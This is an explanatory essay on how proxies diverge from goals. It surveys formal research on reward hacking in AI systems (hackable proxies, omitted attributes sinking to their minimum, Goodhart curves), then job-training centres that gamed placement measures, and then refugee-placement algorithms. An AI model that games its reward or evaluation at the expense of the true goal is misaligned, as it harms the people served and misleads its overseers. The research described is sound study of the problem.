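Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to contracts that fit their theory. Bonuses for finishing on time were common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home renovation. Fast-food companies typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit, while franchisees, who own the long-term value of their business, kept at least 90% of sales. These patterns could have other causes. Holmstrom and Milgrom note, for example, that homeowners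 often change their plans halfway through, which would make a deadline meaningless.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and evaluators score only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives every aspect 1 − λ times its true weight, and adds λ times its weight in the evaluation if the aspect is scored. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts less effort into the unscored aspects than the designer would choose.

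The theorem does not quantify the resulting loss in value. Suppose an agent divides 120 hours between speed, which evaluators score, and fit, which they do not. The two are equally important, and each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. λ is 0.5, and the evaluation gives speed its true weight. The ideal split is 60 hours each. The agent spends 96 on speed and 24 on fit, but total value falls by only about 5%, because the last hours spent on either goal add little.

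Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents receive more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and 100 tools in 4,950, so evaluators will not be able to check them all. This implies that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters, but not that the loss grows. If the agent in the example has 99 more unscored goals, each as important as fit, the loss shrinks to about 0.5%, because the agent still divides its effort correctly among the 100 unscored goals.

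Wang and Huang also state limits to the theorem. It does not apply if the evaluation covers every aspect of quality. The distortion is milder when effort on a scored aspect also improves an unscored one. Because the model fixes the budget, it leaves out the possibility that rewards make people or programs work harder overall.

### When a higher score can never hurt

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a proxy exists that is safe however hard anyone maximises it. The paper compares policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. A proxy and a goal are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can make the goal worse.

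One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together. Rounding the rooms' values can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward them equally. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen. In this setting, an omission is safe as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any one thing included.

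Few proxies stay safe once a system can mix its policies. Suppose three ways of running the housing office have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy ranks them in the right order, so it looks safe. If the office alternates weekly between the best and the worst, the mixture has a true value of 5, below the middle policy's 6. The proxy also scores the mixture 5, but it scores the middle policy only 4, so it wrongly ranks the mixture higher.

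Skalse and colleagues proved that some change of policy will raise the proxy score while lowering the goal score, unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or is useless because it scores every policy the same. This holds when a system can choose from all randomised policies, or from any set in which it can adjust a policy slightly in every direction. It happens because both scores are linear in how often a policy takes each action. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase fastest in the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. The result still holds when the system considers only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy.

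For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is a useful, unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the goal's. For instance, it might give the same score to two policies of slightly different value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line. Policies that differ only in how many of the 120 hours go to quick work do lie on a single line. Along a line, a linear score can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a useful proxy ranks the policies either exactly as the goal does or in reverse. Placement volume ranks them in reverse when quick work succeeds half the time.

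A program that matches families to vacant homes chooses from a finite number of combinations, so safe proxies may well exist for it. The theorem does not show how to find them, and a family's chance of moving in this week was not a safe proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers systems that have the right goal but predict the consequences of their actions wrongly. It calls a predictive model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The model that would have sent all 200 families to the edge of the city is an example, since its goal was to maximise lasting homes. On large sets of policies, exploitable errors are as hard to avoid as hackable proxies. On finite lists of policies they are harder to avoid, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy do not guarantee a safe imperfect model.

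These definitions are very strict because one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is trivial or no system would ever come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as current practice, under which the proxy must correlate with the goal. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy achieves the goal less well than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy that maximised average speed did worse on the true reward than the human drivers.

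By this test, whether the housing office's switch to quick work counts as hacking depends on how many families it settled before. If it worked carefully and settled 32 families a week, switching to quick work that settles 30 counts as hacking, provided that volume and lasting homes had been correlated before. If it settled 25, the same switch counts as an improvement, although careful work would have been better still.

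### Goals that sink to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a system that maximises a proxy for what people want. People care about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled.

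One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the larger an attribute is, the more of that limit each further increase uses up. The table adds an invented starting point and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

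| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best true total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the system shifts resources evenly, the true total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout. At first, a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue. By the middle row the loss and the gain are equal, and after that the loss is larger.

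Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact conditions under which the harm has no limit. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable, as happens when people gain less and less from each further increase. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far. A system that optimises any incomplete proxy for long enough will then push the true total below any given level. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because nothing can fall below zero. The harm from a housing program is limited too, because it can't send a family further from school than the most distant flat on its list.

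An incomplete proxy can also be a good guide for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising the proxy improves the true total if the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources. The proof requires that the changes are small and that the system wastes nothing it takes from the other attributes. In the example, revenue and engagement quality bring the most benefit per unit at the start, but stop doing so when all four attributes reach 5.

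### Where the goal turns down

Many AI researchers use "Goodhart's law" to mean that, as a system maximises a proxy, the true goal first improves and then gets worse. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides. A reward is a direction in that space, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

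Suppose an office can earn up to 10 points in total for speed and fit, and starts with 5 for fit and none for speed. The proxy is the speed score alone, and the goal is the speed score plus twice the fit score.

| | Speed | Fit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Limit reached | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Highest speed | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the office can gain speed without losing fit, so the goal rises. At 10 points it reaches the limit of the combinations of speed and fit it can achieve. From there it loses one point of fit for every point of speed it gains, and the goal falls. If the goal were instead twice the speed plus the fit, it would keep rising, from 5 to 15 to 20.

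The two cases differ in the angle between the proxy and the goal, which is 63 degrees in the first and 27 in the second. At this wall, the goal starts to fall if the angle is more than 45 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues show that any angle below 90 degrees guarantees an improvement at first, as long as the policy starts away from the walls. Each time the policy meets a wall, it changes direction and may start to lower the goal. This becomes more likely with a wider angle and as training goes on. They use the same geometry to derive a rule for stopping training before the goal starts to fall.

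To find out how often the goal rises and then falls, they trained policies in simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, using pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for housing offices, but it does show that the fall is far from inevitable. An earlier set of experiments, which Skalse and colleagues cite, used hand-designed proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

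A weaker optimiser may be safer if the damage comes from maximising a proxy too far. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove this for an extreme case, an AI that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set no higher than what an untrained system would achieve. An untrained robot, for example, falls over, which is useless but harmless. A system that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises an imperfect proxy can reach catastrophic outcomes that a clumsy system would not. Under their conditions, designers could prevent this only by specifying what they want in impractical detail or by limiting the system's capabilities. With the right limit, the same proxy produces valuable results.

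The proof assumes a system that finds the exact maximum of its proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training does not produce such systems, because a trained model does not fully maximise even the objective it was trained on. A program that assigns families to homes often does find the exact maximum, but only among the homes on its list.

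## Job programmes judged by quick placements

American job training in the 1980s and 1990s is a rare, well-documented case of how a public agency's proxy relates to its goal. The federal government rewarded training centres for getting people into work quickly, and commissioned a randomised experiment to measure how much the centres raised people's earnings. Economists could therefore compare the quick placements the government rewarded with the earnings gains Congress wanted.

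### How training centres earned awards

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 set up the largest federal training programme of its day for disadvantaged workers. Local centres offered vocational classes, subsidised on-the-job training and help with looking for work. Congress directed the centres to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" these services. It told officials to judge the return on the money by how much the programme raised participants' employment and earnings and reduced their dependence on welfare. Much of the gain from learning a trade comes years after the course.

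Officials paid for results they could count sooner. For adults, the main measures were the share of people in work when they left the programme, their average hourly wage then, and their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. The two pay measures covered only people with jobs, so trainees who found no work did not lower them. None of the four measures accounted for how trainees would have done without the programme's training.

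*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) explains how the awards worked. Officials set each centre a numerical standard on every measure, adjusted for conditions outside its control, and a centre usually had to beat some or all of these to qualify. In 1987 the average award was worth 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was worth nearly 60%. Centres had to spend at least 70% of the award on training, and there is little evidence that managers paid themselves large bonuses from the rest. Managers also wanted awards because they could help more clients and improve their professional standing, and local politicians cited the awards as proof of their success against poverty.

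### Choosing the day a trainee leaves

Two of the book's editors, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, studied how centres responded. The most important measure at the time was the employment rate on the day people left the programme, and a centre could wait up to 90 days after training ended to record that exit. A centre that wanted a high rate would record the exits of people with jobs immediately and keep everyone else enrolled until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

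Courty and Marschke found that this kind of timing raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, so almost a fifth of the reported rate came from the choice of date. The extra jobs were real, but some people find work over time however well they were trained.

Centres had a second reason to time the exits they recorded, because each standard applied to a whole programme year. Suppose a centre needs 60% of the people who leave in a year to have jobs. By the last day of the year it has recorded 100 exits, and another 20 people have finished training without finding work. It can record those 20 exits this year or next.

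| People with jobs among the 100 | Best choice for the centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Record all 20 today | 75/120 = 62.5%, still enough for an award |
| 66 | Record 10 today and keep 10 back | 66/110 = 60%, just enough |
| 55 | Record all 20 today | No award this year, but a clean start to the next |

If E of the N people who have left have jobs and the standard is s, a centre above the standard can record up to E/s − N more unemployed people and still meet it. In the middle row, this is 66/0.6 − 100 = 10.

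The records fit this pattern. Centres waited longer to record the exits of unemployed people than those of employed people. They waited less when the training had finished in the last three months of the programme year, especially if the centre was far above or far below its standard.

Courty and Marschke argue that manipulating exit dates harmed trainees as well as distorting the statistics. Training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated exit dates more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, at the end of the programme year, and people who were in training that month gained less from their training. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. For example, a badly run centre might teach poorly and also manipulate its dates, without one causing the other.

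Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) describe other tactics in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*. Some centres enrolled people for job-search help or on-the-job training only after those people had found a job, so that each enrolment counted as a success from the start. Some kept people in "dead-end job clubs" if they had not found work. When the government began to put more weight on results 13 weeks after exit, centres appeared to use small payments, such as travel allowances, to keep former trainees in work until they were counted.

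Competition between contractors created similar pressures. Carolyn Heinrich studied a county agency near Chicago that hired other organisations to train people. It judged their bids mainly on placement rates, cost per placement and starting wages. Contractors that reached at least 90% of their planned enrolments, placements and spending could earn extra points in the next round of bidding. Caseworkers said they gave the standards little weight, but they tended to enrol the applicants easiest to place. As budgets shrank, the agency kept up its client numbers by offering cheaper but less cost-effective services.

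Officials could also misjudge which measures were harmful. In its early years, the system rewarded a low cost per placement. The government dropped this measure around 1990 because it seemed to discourage longer training. Marschke found that centres then offered more vocational classes, which the cost measure had discouraged. These classes were the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training but raised earnings the least. Around the same time, the switch from measuring results at exit to measuring them three months later seems to have encouraged more useful training, but dropping the cost measure offset the benefit.

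### Checking the measures against an experiment

Even if every centre had recorded exits honestly, the measures might have rewarded the wrong things. The National JTPA Study made it possible to test this. The researchers first selected centres at random, but too many refused, so the study took place at 16 centres that volunteered, out of more than 600. The 16 were varied and similar to the rest on average, but the results are still only suggestive for the programme as a whole.

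At each centre, the researchers randomly divided people the centre had accepted into two groups. One group could use the centre's services, and the other could not for 18 months. Surveys recorded employment and earnings after about 18 months and, for a random part of the sample, after about 30 months.

An experiment like this measures the average impact on a group, but not each person's gain. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) deals with this problem in two ways. The first is to compare groups of people.

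1. They sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by race, age, education, marital status, time since last job, receipt of cash welfare, receipt of food stamps, and training centre.
2. For each group, they subtracted the average earnings of people without access from those of people with access.
3. They divided the result by the share of people with access who enrolled, since 41% of the men and 37% of the women with access dropped out before taking part. If access raised a group's average earnings by $600 and 60% of its members enrolled, the gain per participant was $1,000.
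4. They tested whether the groups with better results on the official measures were also the groups that gained more.

The table shows results for earnings gains, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means that groups with better measured results tended to gain more from the programme.

| Official measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
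| Hourly wage at exit, per $1 | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | $465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks, per $1 | −$4 (9) | −$12 (37) | $7 (7) | −$21 (32) |
| Employment rate at exit | −$118 (942) | −$2,066 (3,929) | $2,543 (1,385) | $3,674 (5,869) |
| Employment rate after 13 weeks | $1,513 (1,482) | −$1,873 (6,237) | $2,579 (2,487) | $18,716 (9,842) |

The first figure means that women who left the programme earning $1 an hour more than another group tended to gain $578 less from the programme over 18 months. The employment figures compare a group in which everyone has a job with one in which nobody does. A more realistic gap of ten percentage points corresponds to a tenth of each employment figure, so the largest figure in the table becomes about $1,870.

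Most of the women's figures are negative, which would mean that the awards encouraged centres to favour the groups that gained least, but the standard errors are large. Heckman and colleagues made the same comparisons for the share of months people spent in work, for a total of 32. Twenty of the 32 coefficients are negative, but only seven are significant at the 10% level (four negative and three positive), and chance alone would produce about three. The three positive ones are all for men's employment rates, the only measures with any support from the data.

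There is therefore only fairly weak evidence that the measures pointed the wrong way, but stronger evidence that they were poor guides. None of them explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between groups. Part of the rest was sampling error in the estimated gains, which no measure could have predicted, but luck would still determine much of the award to a centre paid on such a measure. Measuring results 13 weeks after exit instead of on the day of exit usually weakened the relationship. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the short-run results had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-run impact.

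They found six other studies of the same question, and four reached similar conclusions. One concerned Job Corps, a federal programme for disadvantaged young people. That study compared centres that had ranked high, medium and low in the official performance tables, and found no systematic difference in their impact.

The most favourable of the six studies looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients to care for people at home. Participants with higher early employment and earnings tended to have larger gains. They all had similar backgrounds and received the same training, for an occupation that was short of workers. Few are likely to have gone on to further study, which lowers earnings at first. In a varied programme like JTPA, differences in background, training and further study may hide the link between early results and eventual gains.

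### Services and effort

Comparing groups of trainees also misses cases where a centre responds to awards by changing the service it gives to the same people. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups and two services.

| | Impact of a class | Measured result of a class | Impact of job-search help | Measured result of job-search help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
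| Group B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

A centre that maximises impact sends group A to a class and gives group B job-search help. The combined impact for the two groups is 140, and the combined measured result is 60. If the centre is paid for measured results, it gives both groups job-search help, which raises the measured result to 80 but reduces the impact to 80. Anyone who studied the centre after the change would see two groups with the same result and the same impact, and could not detect the loss.

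The comparison could also miss a benefit, because awards that made staff work harder may have increased everyone's gains by the same amount, leaving the differences between groups unchanged. There was almost no evidence on this question for job programmes, except from a British study by Simon Burgess and colleagues of team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, the public employment service. The bonuses improved productivity in small teams but not in large ones. According to Courty and Marschke, the bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the measures of quality, which were less precise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort predicts this pattern.

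### How little creaming seems to have cost

Critics of JTPA worried most about creaming, the practice of enrolling applicants who were already likely to find work. Creaming wastes money if people with poor prospects gain much more from training than others do, but Heckman and colleagues found little sign of such a difference.

Their second method was to rank people by earnings. They assumed that training does not change anyone's rank, so the median earner with access to training would also have been the median earner without it. If the median earner made $6,000 over 18 months with access and $5,200 without it, the gain at the median would be $800. Repeating this at every percentile shows whether the gains go mainly to low or high earners.

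Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing in either group, so their estimated gain was zero. Between the 20th and 90th percentiles, the gain was roughly constant at about $800 over 18 months, and it was larger only in the top tenth. The estimates for men were less precise but also showed no steady rise or fall. A centre that picked women with good prospects over women with middling ones would have improved its measured results without much changing its impact. Passing over women who would earn nothing either way would have increased its impact.

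This argument assumes that training did not change how people ranked relative to one another, which nobody can check directly. If training helped some people overtake others, individual gains could be very uneven even though the gaps between percentiles were not.

Comparing groups does not require the assumption, and the results were mixed. Women on cash welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while the estimate for other women was a loss of about $900. Since women on welfare tended to earn less after the programme, a centre that avoided them would have reduced its impact. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained about $2,800 over 18 months, and those outside the labour force lost about $2,200, so creaming would have increased impact among men. Most other differences between groups were too uncertain to interpret. Heckman and colleagues concluded that creaming probably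 caused only modest gains or losses in efficiency.

By the same reasoning, a centre would have given up little by favouring the applicants in greatest need, which was also a goal of the act. When two applicants would gain about the same amount, choosing between them is a question of fairness, which the centre's employment rate does not help to answer.

The finding is also limited to people the centres had accepted. At one of the 16 sites, in Corpus Christi, Texas, only about a third of applicants reached the random draw. If staff had already turned away the people who would have gained the most, the experiment would not show it.

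It is also hard to tell how much creaming took place. The programme had room for fewer than 3% of eligible people, so staff had plenty of opportunity to choose. But staff selection is not the only possible cause of differences between participants and the eligible population. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, divided participation into five stages: being eligible, knowing about the programme, applying, being accepted and enrolling. Much of the difference between groups arose in the first two stages, where staff had little or no influence. At the last stage, where staff had the most control, they found patterns consistent with creaming, but the same patterns could appear if people with better prospects were more willing to enrol.

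Heckman and colleagues consider the problem of creaming, or choosing the most employable applicants, "overstated". They think centre staff did respond to the awards, but that creaming did less damage than critics feared because the gains from training were modest and fairly even. They suggest spending more on telling eligible people about the programme.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, kept much of the system. It measured results six months after exit, which made the dates harder to manipulate. It also introduced a measure of how much people's earnings had risen since before they enrolled. This measure could still overstate the impact of training, because people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings would usually recover somewhat anyway. A centre could therefore report a rise even if its training was worthless. In 2002 Congress's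 audit office reported that the need to meet targets might still be the main factor in deciding who got help.

### Temporary and permanent jobs in Detroit

All of these measures treat jobs that pay the same wage as much the same. In *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (2010), the economists David Autor and Susan Houseman tested whether the kind of job matters. They studied Work First, a programme in Detroit that required welfare recipients to look for work. Some participants found jobs through temporary agencies, while employers hired others directly.

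Agency jobs start quickly, which makes them useful to a contractor that has to place people. Supporters saw them as a route to permanent work. Comparing the later earnings of people who took agency jobs with those of people who didn't would not show whether the supporters were right, because those who took agency jobs may have had worse prospects to begin with.

Detroit's programme allowed a better comparison because it assigned clients to contractors in rotation, so chance largely determined which contractor a person got. Some contractors placed clients in agency jobs much more often than others. Suppose one contractor places 30 of every 100 clients in agency jobs, another places 20, and they are otherwise alike. If the first contractor's clients later earn $50 less on average, that is $5,000 less per 100 clients, or $500 less for each of the ten additional agency jobs. The method works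 only if the contractors do not differ in other ways that affect earnings, such as the quality of their advice.

Autor and Houseman found that direct-hire jobs substantially increased people's earnings and employment over the next seven quarters, while agency jobs did not improve either and may have reduced them. These estimates apply only to people whose kind of job depended on which contractor they happened to get. A placement target is most likely to affect these people, because their contractor can choose where to send them. A contractor paid per placement would earn the same from either kind of job.

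### Risk scores and the people who gain from counselling

Employment services increasingly use algorithms to decide whom to help. Many of these algorithms predict each person's risk of long-term unemployment, so that counsellors can start with the people at highest risk. This is the opposite of creaming, but it has a similar weakness, since counselling will not necessarily reduce a high-risk person's chance of staying unemployed.

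Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn studied jobseekers in Belgium. They found that job-search counselling got people into work faster but had little effect on those at the greatest risk of long-term unemployment, according to a notice from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics (*VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors*, 2026). The economists recommend combining predictions of risk with predictions of responsiveness, meaning how much a person's prospects improve with help, and argue that this would make scarce support substantially more effective.

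An invented example shows why the two predictions can lead to different choices. A job centre has 100 counselling places and three groups of 100 jobseekers.

| Risk of long-term unemployment | In work after a year without counselling | In work after a year with counselling | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 87 | 2 |
| Medium | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| High | 15 | 17 | 2 |

A centre that wants the highest employment rate among the people it counsels will choose the low-risk group and report 87%, while one that follows the risk score will choose the high-risk group. Either choice gets two more people into work than no counselling would, whereas choosing the medium-risk group would get 15 more into work.

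A person's risk of long-term unemployment may still deserve some weight, because a job might matter more to someone who would otherwise spend years out of work than to someone who would have found one a month later. The centre has to decide how much weight to give it.

Responsiveness is also harder to predict than risk. A service can estimate risk from ordinary records of who found work and when. To estimate responsiveness, it has to compare similar people who did and did not receive counselling, and it learns little if its staff have always sent the same kind of person to counselling.

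The effect of any such score also depends on whether staff use it. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, found that in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the jobseekers in their sample to counselling. They compared its choices with those of counsellors and of jobseekers who opted in. The counsellors seemed to have valuable information of their own about who was likely to find work. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that caseworkers are bad at predicting who will gain from a programme, because a counsellor may correctly expect someone to find a job soon without knowing whether counselling would make any difference.

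The Belgian result concerns one kind of help, and the people at highest risk may respond to another. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn stress that the hardest to help need different support. Ryan's *A Helping Hand Goes a Long Way* examines a more intensive service for long-term welfare recipients in Canada. Everyone in the experiment could receive a temporary subsidy for working, and a randomly chosen group was also offered intensive employment support. Tax records show that the support raised participants' annual earnings by 20% to 27% over the next 20 years. People who received it searched for jobs more and changed jobs more often, which may be how they reached better-paying employers. Under a programme that rewarded contractors for keeping people in their first job, some of those moves would have counted as failures.

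## Placing refugees where they are predicted to find work

Governments often decide where in the country refugees will first live, which affects whether they find work. Officials used to base this decision mainly on where there was room. Since 2017, agencies in several countries have tried software that recommends the place where each family's job prospects look best. The American tools aimed at employment 90 days after arrival. The Swiss government chose a longer measure, the share of months refugees spend in work over three years. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report how the Swiss tool performed in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

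### From predictions to a recommended town

Researchers at Stanford University and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch, the tool used in the Swiss trial. Another team developed Annie Moore for HIAS, an American resettlement agency that began using it in 2017. Both tools predict, score and assign, as the housing program does.

In Switzerland, GeoMatch uses a separate statistical model for each of the country's 26 cantons, or regions. Each model predicts what share of the next three years an adult would spend in work there, based on their gender, age, marital status, nationality, native language, family size and date of arrival. Separate models allow the same trait to count differently in different cantons. Being young, for example, might help someone find work much more in a canton with many construction jobs than in one with mostly office jobs.

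The models learn from refugees whom officials placed in earlier years. If officials had always sent the same kind of person to the same place, the records would not show how such people fare elsewhere, which is known as the problem of selective labels. But officials seem to have paid little attention to employment when choosing placements. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, estimated that one American agency's placements led to only slightly better employment than random ones would have. This suggests that similar people went to many different towns.

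Families stay together, so the software has to combine its predictions for the adults into one score. The Swiss government asked for the average. Annie Moore uses the expected number of family members who find work, and some American studies of GeoMatch use the chance that at least one adult finds work. The choice of score can change the recommendation, as in this invented example of a couple.

| | First adult's chance of work | Second adult's chance of work | Average | Expected number in work | Chance that at least one works |
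|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 71.5% |
| Town B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 64% |

Town B scores higher under the first two rules, and town A scores higher under the third. An agency that wants every household to have a wage would choose the third rule, while one that wants as many adults as possible in work would choose the expected number. The average and the expected number always give the same best town for any one couple, but they can give different answers about which of two families should get the last place in a town, because the expected number gives more weight to larger families.

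*Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes Annie Moore's assignment step, which is similar to the housing program's. Each local office has a yearly capacity counted in people, so a family of five uses five places. If an office has no interpreter for a family's language, Annie Moore rules out the match by setting its score to minus infinity.

The agency has to place each family, or each week's group of families, before it knows who will arrive later in the year, which makes the best placements harder to calculate. For example, two towns might each have one place left. Today's family has a 50% chance of work in Eastville and a 45% chance in Westville. Next week's family will have a 60% chance in Eastville and a 30% chance in Westville. If the agency gives each family the best town available when it arrives, it can expect 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 families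 in work. If it keeps Eastville free for next week's family, it can expect 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05.

Ahani and colleagues found in HIAS's records that the same local office was the best choice for a large share of families, including some who would have done almost as well elsewhere. A program that considered only the current week filled that office early in the year, leaving no room for later families who would have gained much more from it.

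Both tools deal with this by simulating future arrivals. For each office, Annie Moore adds the current family's score there to the expected total for later families, given the places that would remain, and recommends the office with the highest sum. The Swiss version of GeoMatch works out the best overall plan for each of many possible futures, then recommends the canton least likely to conflict with the best plan. In both countries, a placement officer can overrule the software.

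In simulations with HIAS's data from 2014 to 2019, Annie Moore's method achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with around 90% for the week-by-week approach. The simulations assume the predicted chances of employment are correct, so they test the assignment step but not whether refugees would actually find more work.

### Why 90 days

The American measure matches the period that federal grants paid for. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the State Department gave voluntary agencies a fixed sum per refugee for food, clothing, shelter and help with finding work during the first 90 days. Its agreements with the agencies set self-sufficiency through employment as the ultimate goal, to be reached as soon as feasible.

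When researchers built the placement tools, the government was already assessing each agency every year on how many refugees found work within 90 days of arrival. According to *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (Bansak, Lee and colleagues, 2024), this was the key measure of integration that Congress received. Local offices therefore recorded it carefully, so the researchers had employment outcomes for thousands of past placements, available within months of each arrival.

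Records of later outcomes were much less complete. The Migration Policy Institute's *What Drives Refugees’ High Poverty in the Early Years after U.S. Resettlement?* points out that the government's annual survey of refugees covers only their first five years and does not follow the same people over time. Switzerland's asylum register, by contrast, links each refugee to the periods of employment that employers report. An American team that wanted to maximise employment after three years would first have had to collect the data.

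### Survival jobs

A count of people in work after 90 days treats all jobs alike. It leaves out the benefit of an English course or a professional licence that would delay a first job but lead to a better one. Agencies knew the government would judge them on this count, so they had a reason to steer refugees towards whatever work was available.

*Explaining refugee employment declines* (Kreisberg, de Graauw and Gleeson, 2021) draws on 61 interviews in 17 American cities. Staff at refugee organisations said that agencies were under pressure to find jobs quickly, so they built relationships with large employers that could take many people at once, such as hotels, restaurant chains and poultry plants. Interviewees called these positions "survival jobs". Some refugees from Atlanta worked at poultry plants about two hours from their homes. An employee of an organisation in San Francisco said that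 the local agency had advised people with degrees to take minimum-wage manual work. Other federal employment programmes allowed six or eight months instead of 90 days, but they also focused on the first job.

Kreisberg and colleagues also analysed a national survey of 3,993 immigrants who became permanent residents in 2003. That year, the refugees' odds of having a job were about 58% higher than those of other immigrants with similar education, English and backgrounds. About five years later their odds were 36% lower, and employment had fallen among refugees while rising among the other immigrants.

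The interviews suggest that poor first jobs contributed to this fall, but the survey can't confirm it. The immigrants had been in the country five years on average when the survey began, so it did not cover most of their first jobs. Almost half of the original respondents had dropped out by the second round, which overlapped with the 2008 financial crisis. Refugees may also have lost work for reasons the survey did not record, such as the effects of trauma.

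Other refugees kept their first jobs for years without advancing. *The Survival Job Trap* (2021), a study of one Chicago agency between 2008 and 2016, found many refugees still working for the agency's partner employers five years after arrival, many of them at or near the poverty line. Even a measure of job retention would have counted these placements as successes, because they were stable even though the jobs did not suit the refugees.

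Retention also depends on the job and the city, not only on the worker. *Job Retention Among Resettled Refugees in The US* examined which of 1,787 refugees in four New England cities kept a job for at least 90 days. The factors included pay, education, gender and whether the job was permanent, but the pattern differed from city to city. A tool that predicted retention would therefore need a separate model for each place, as GeoMatch already has for employment.

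Work often failed to lift refugee households out of poverty. Between 2016 and 2018, two-thirds to three-quarters of refugees who had arrived in the previous five years had incomes below the federal poverty level, according to the Migration Policy Institute. The institute also reports a recent survey of 336 Afghan households in St. Louis and Portland, in which 73% of working heads of household had jobs with little or no chance of advancement. It blames the pressure to work quickly, as well as weak English, unrecognised qualifications and the cost of transport and childcare.

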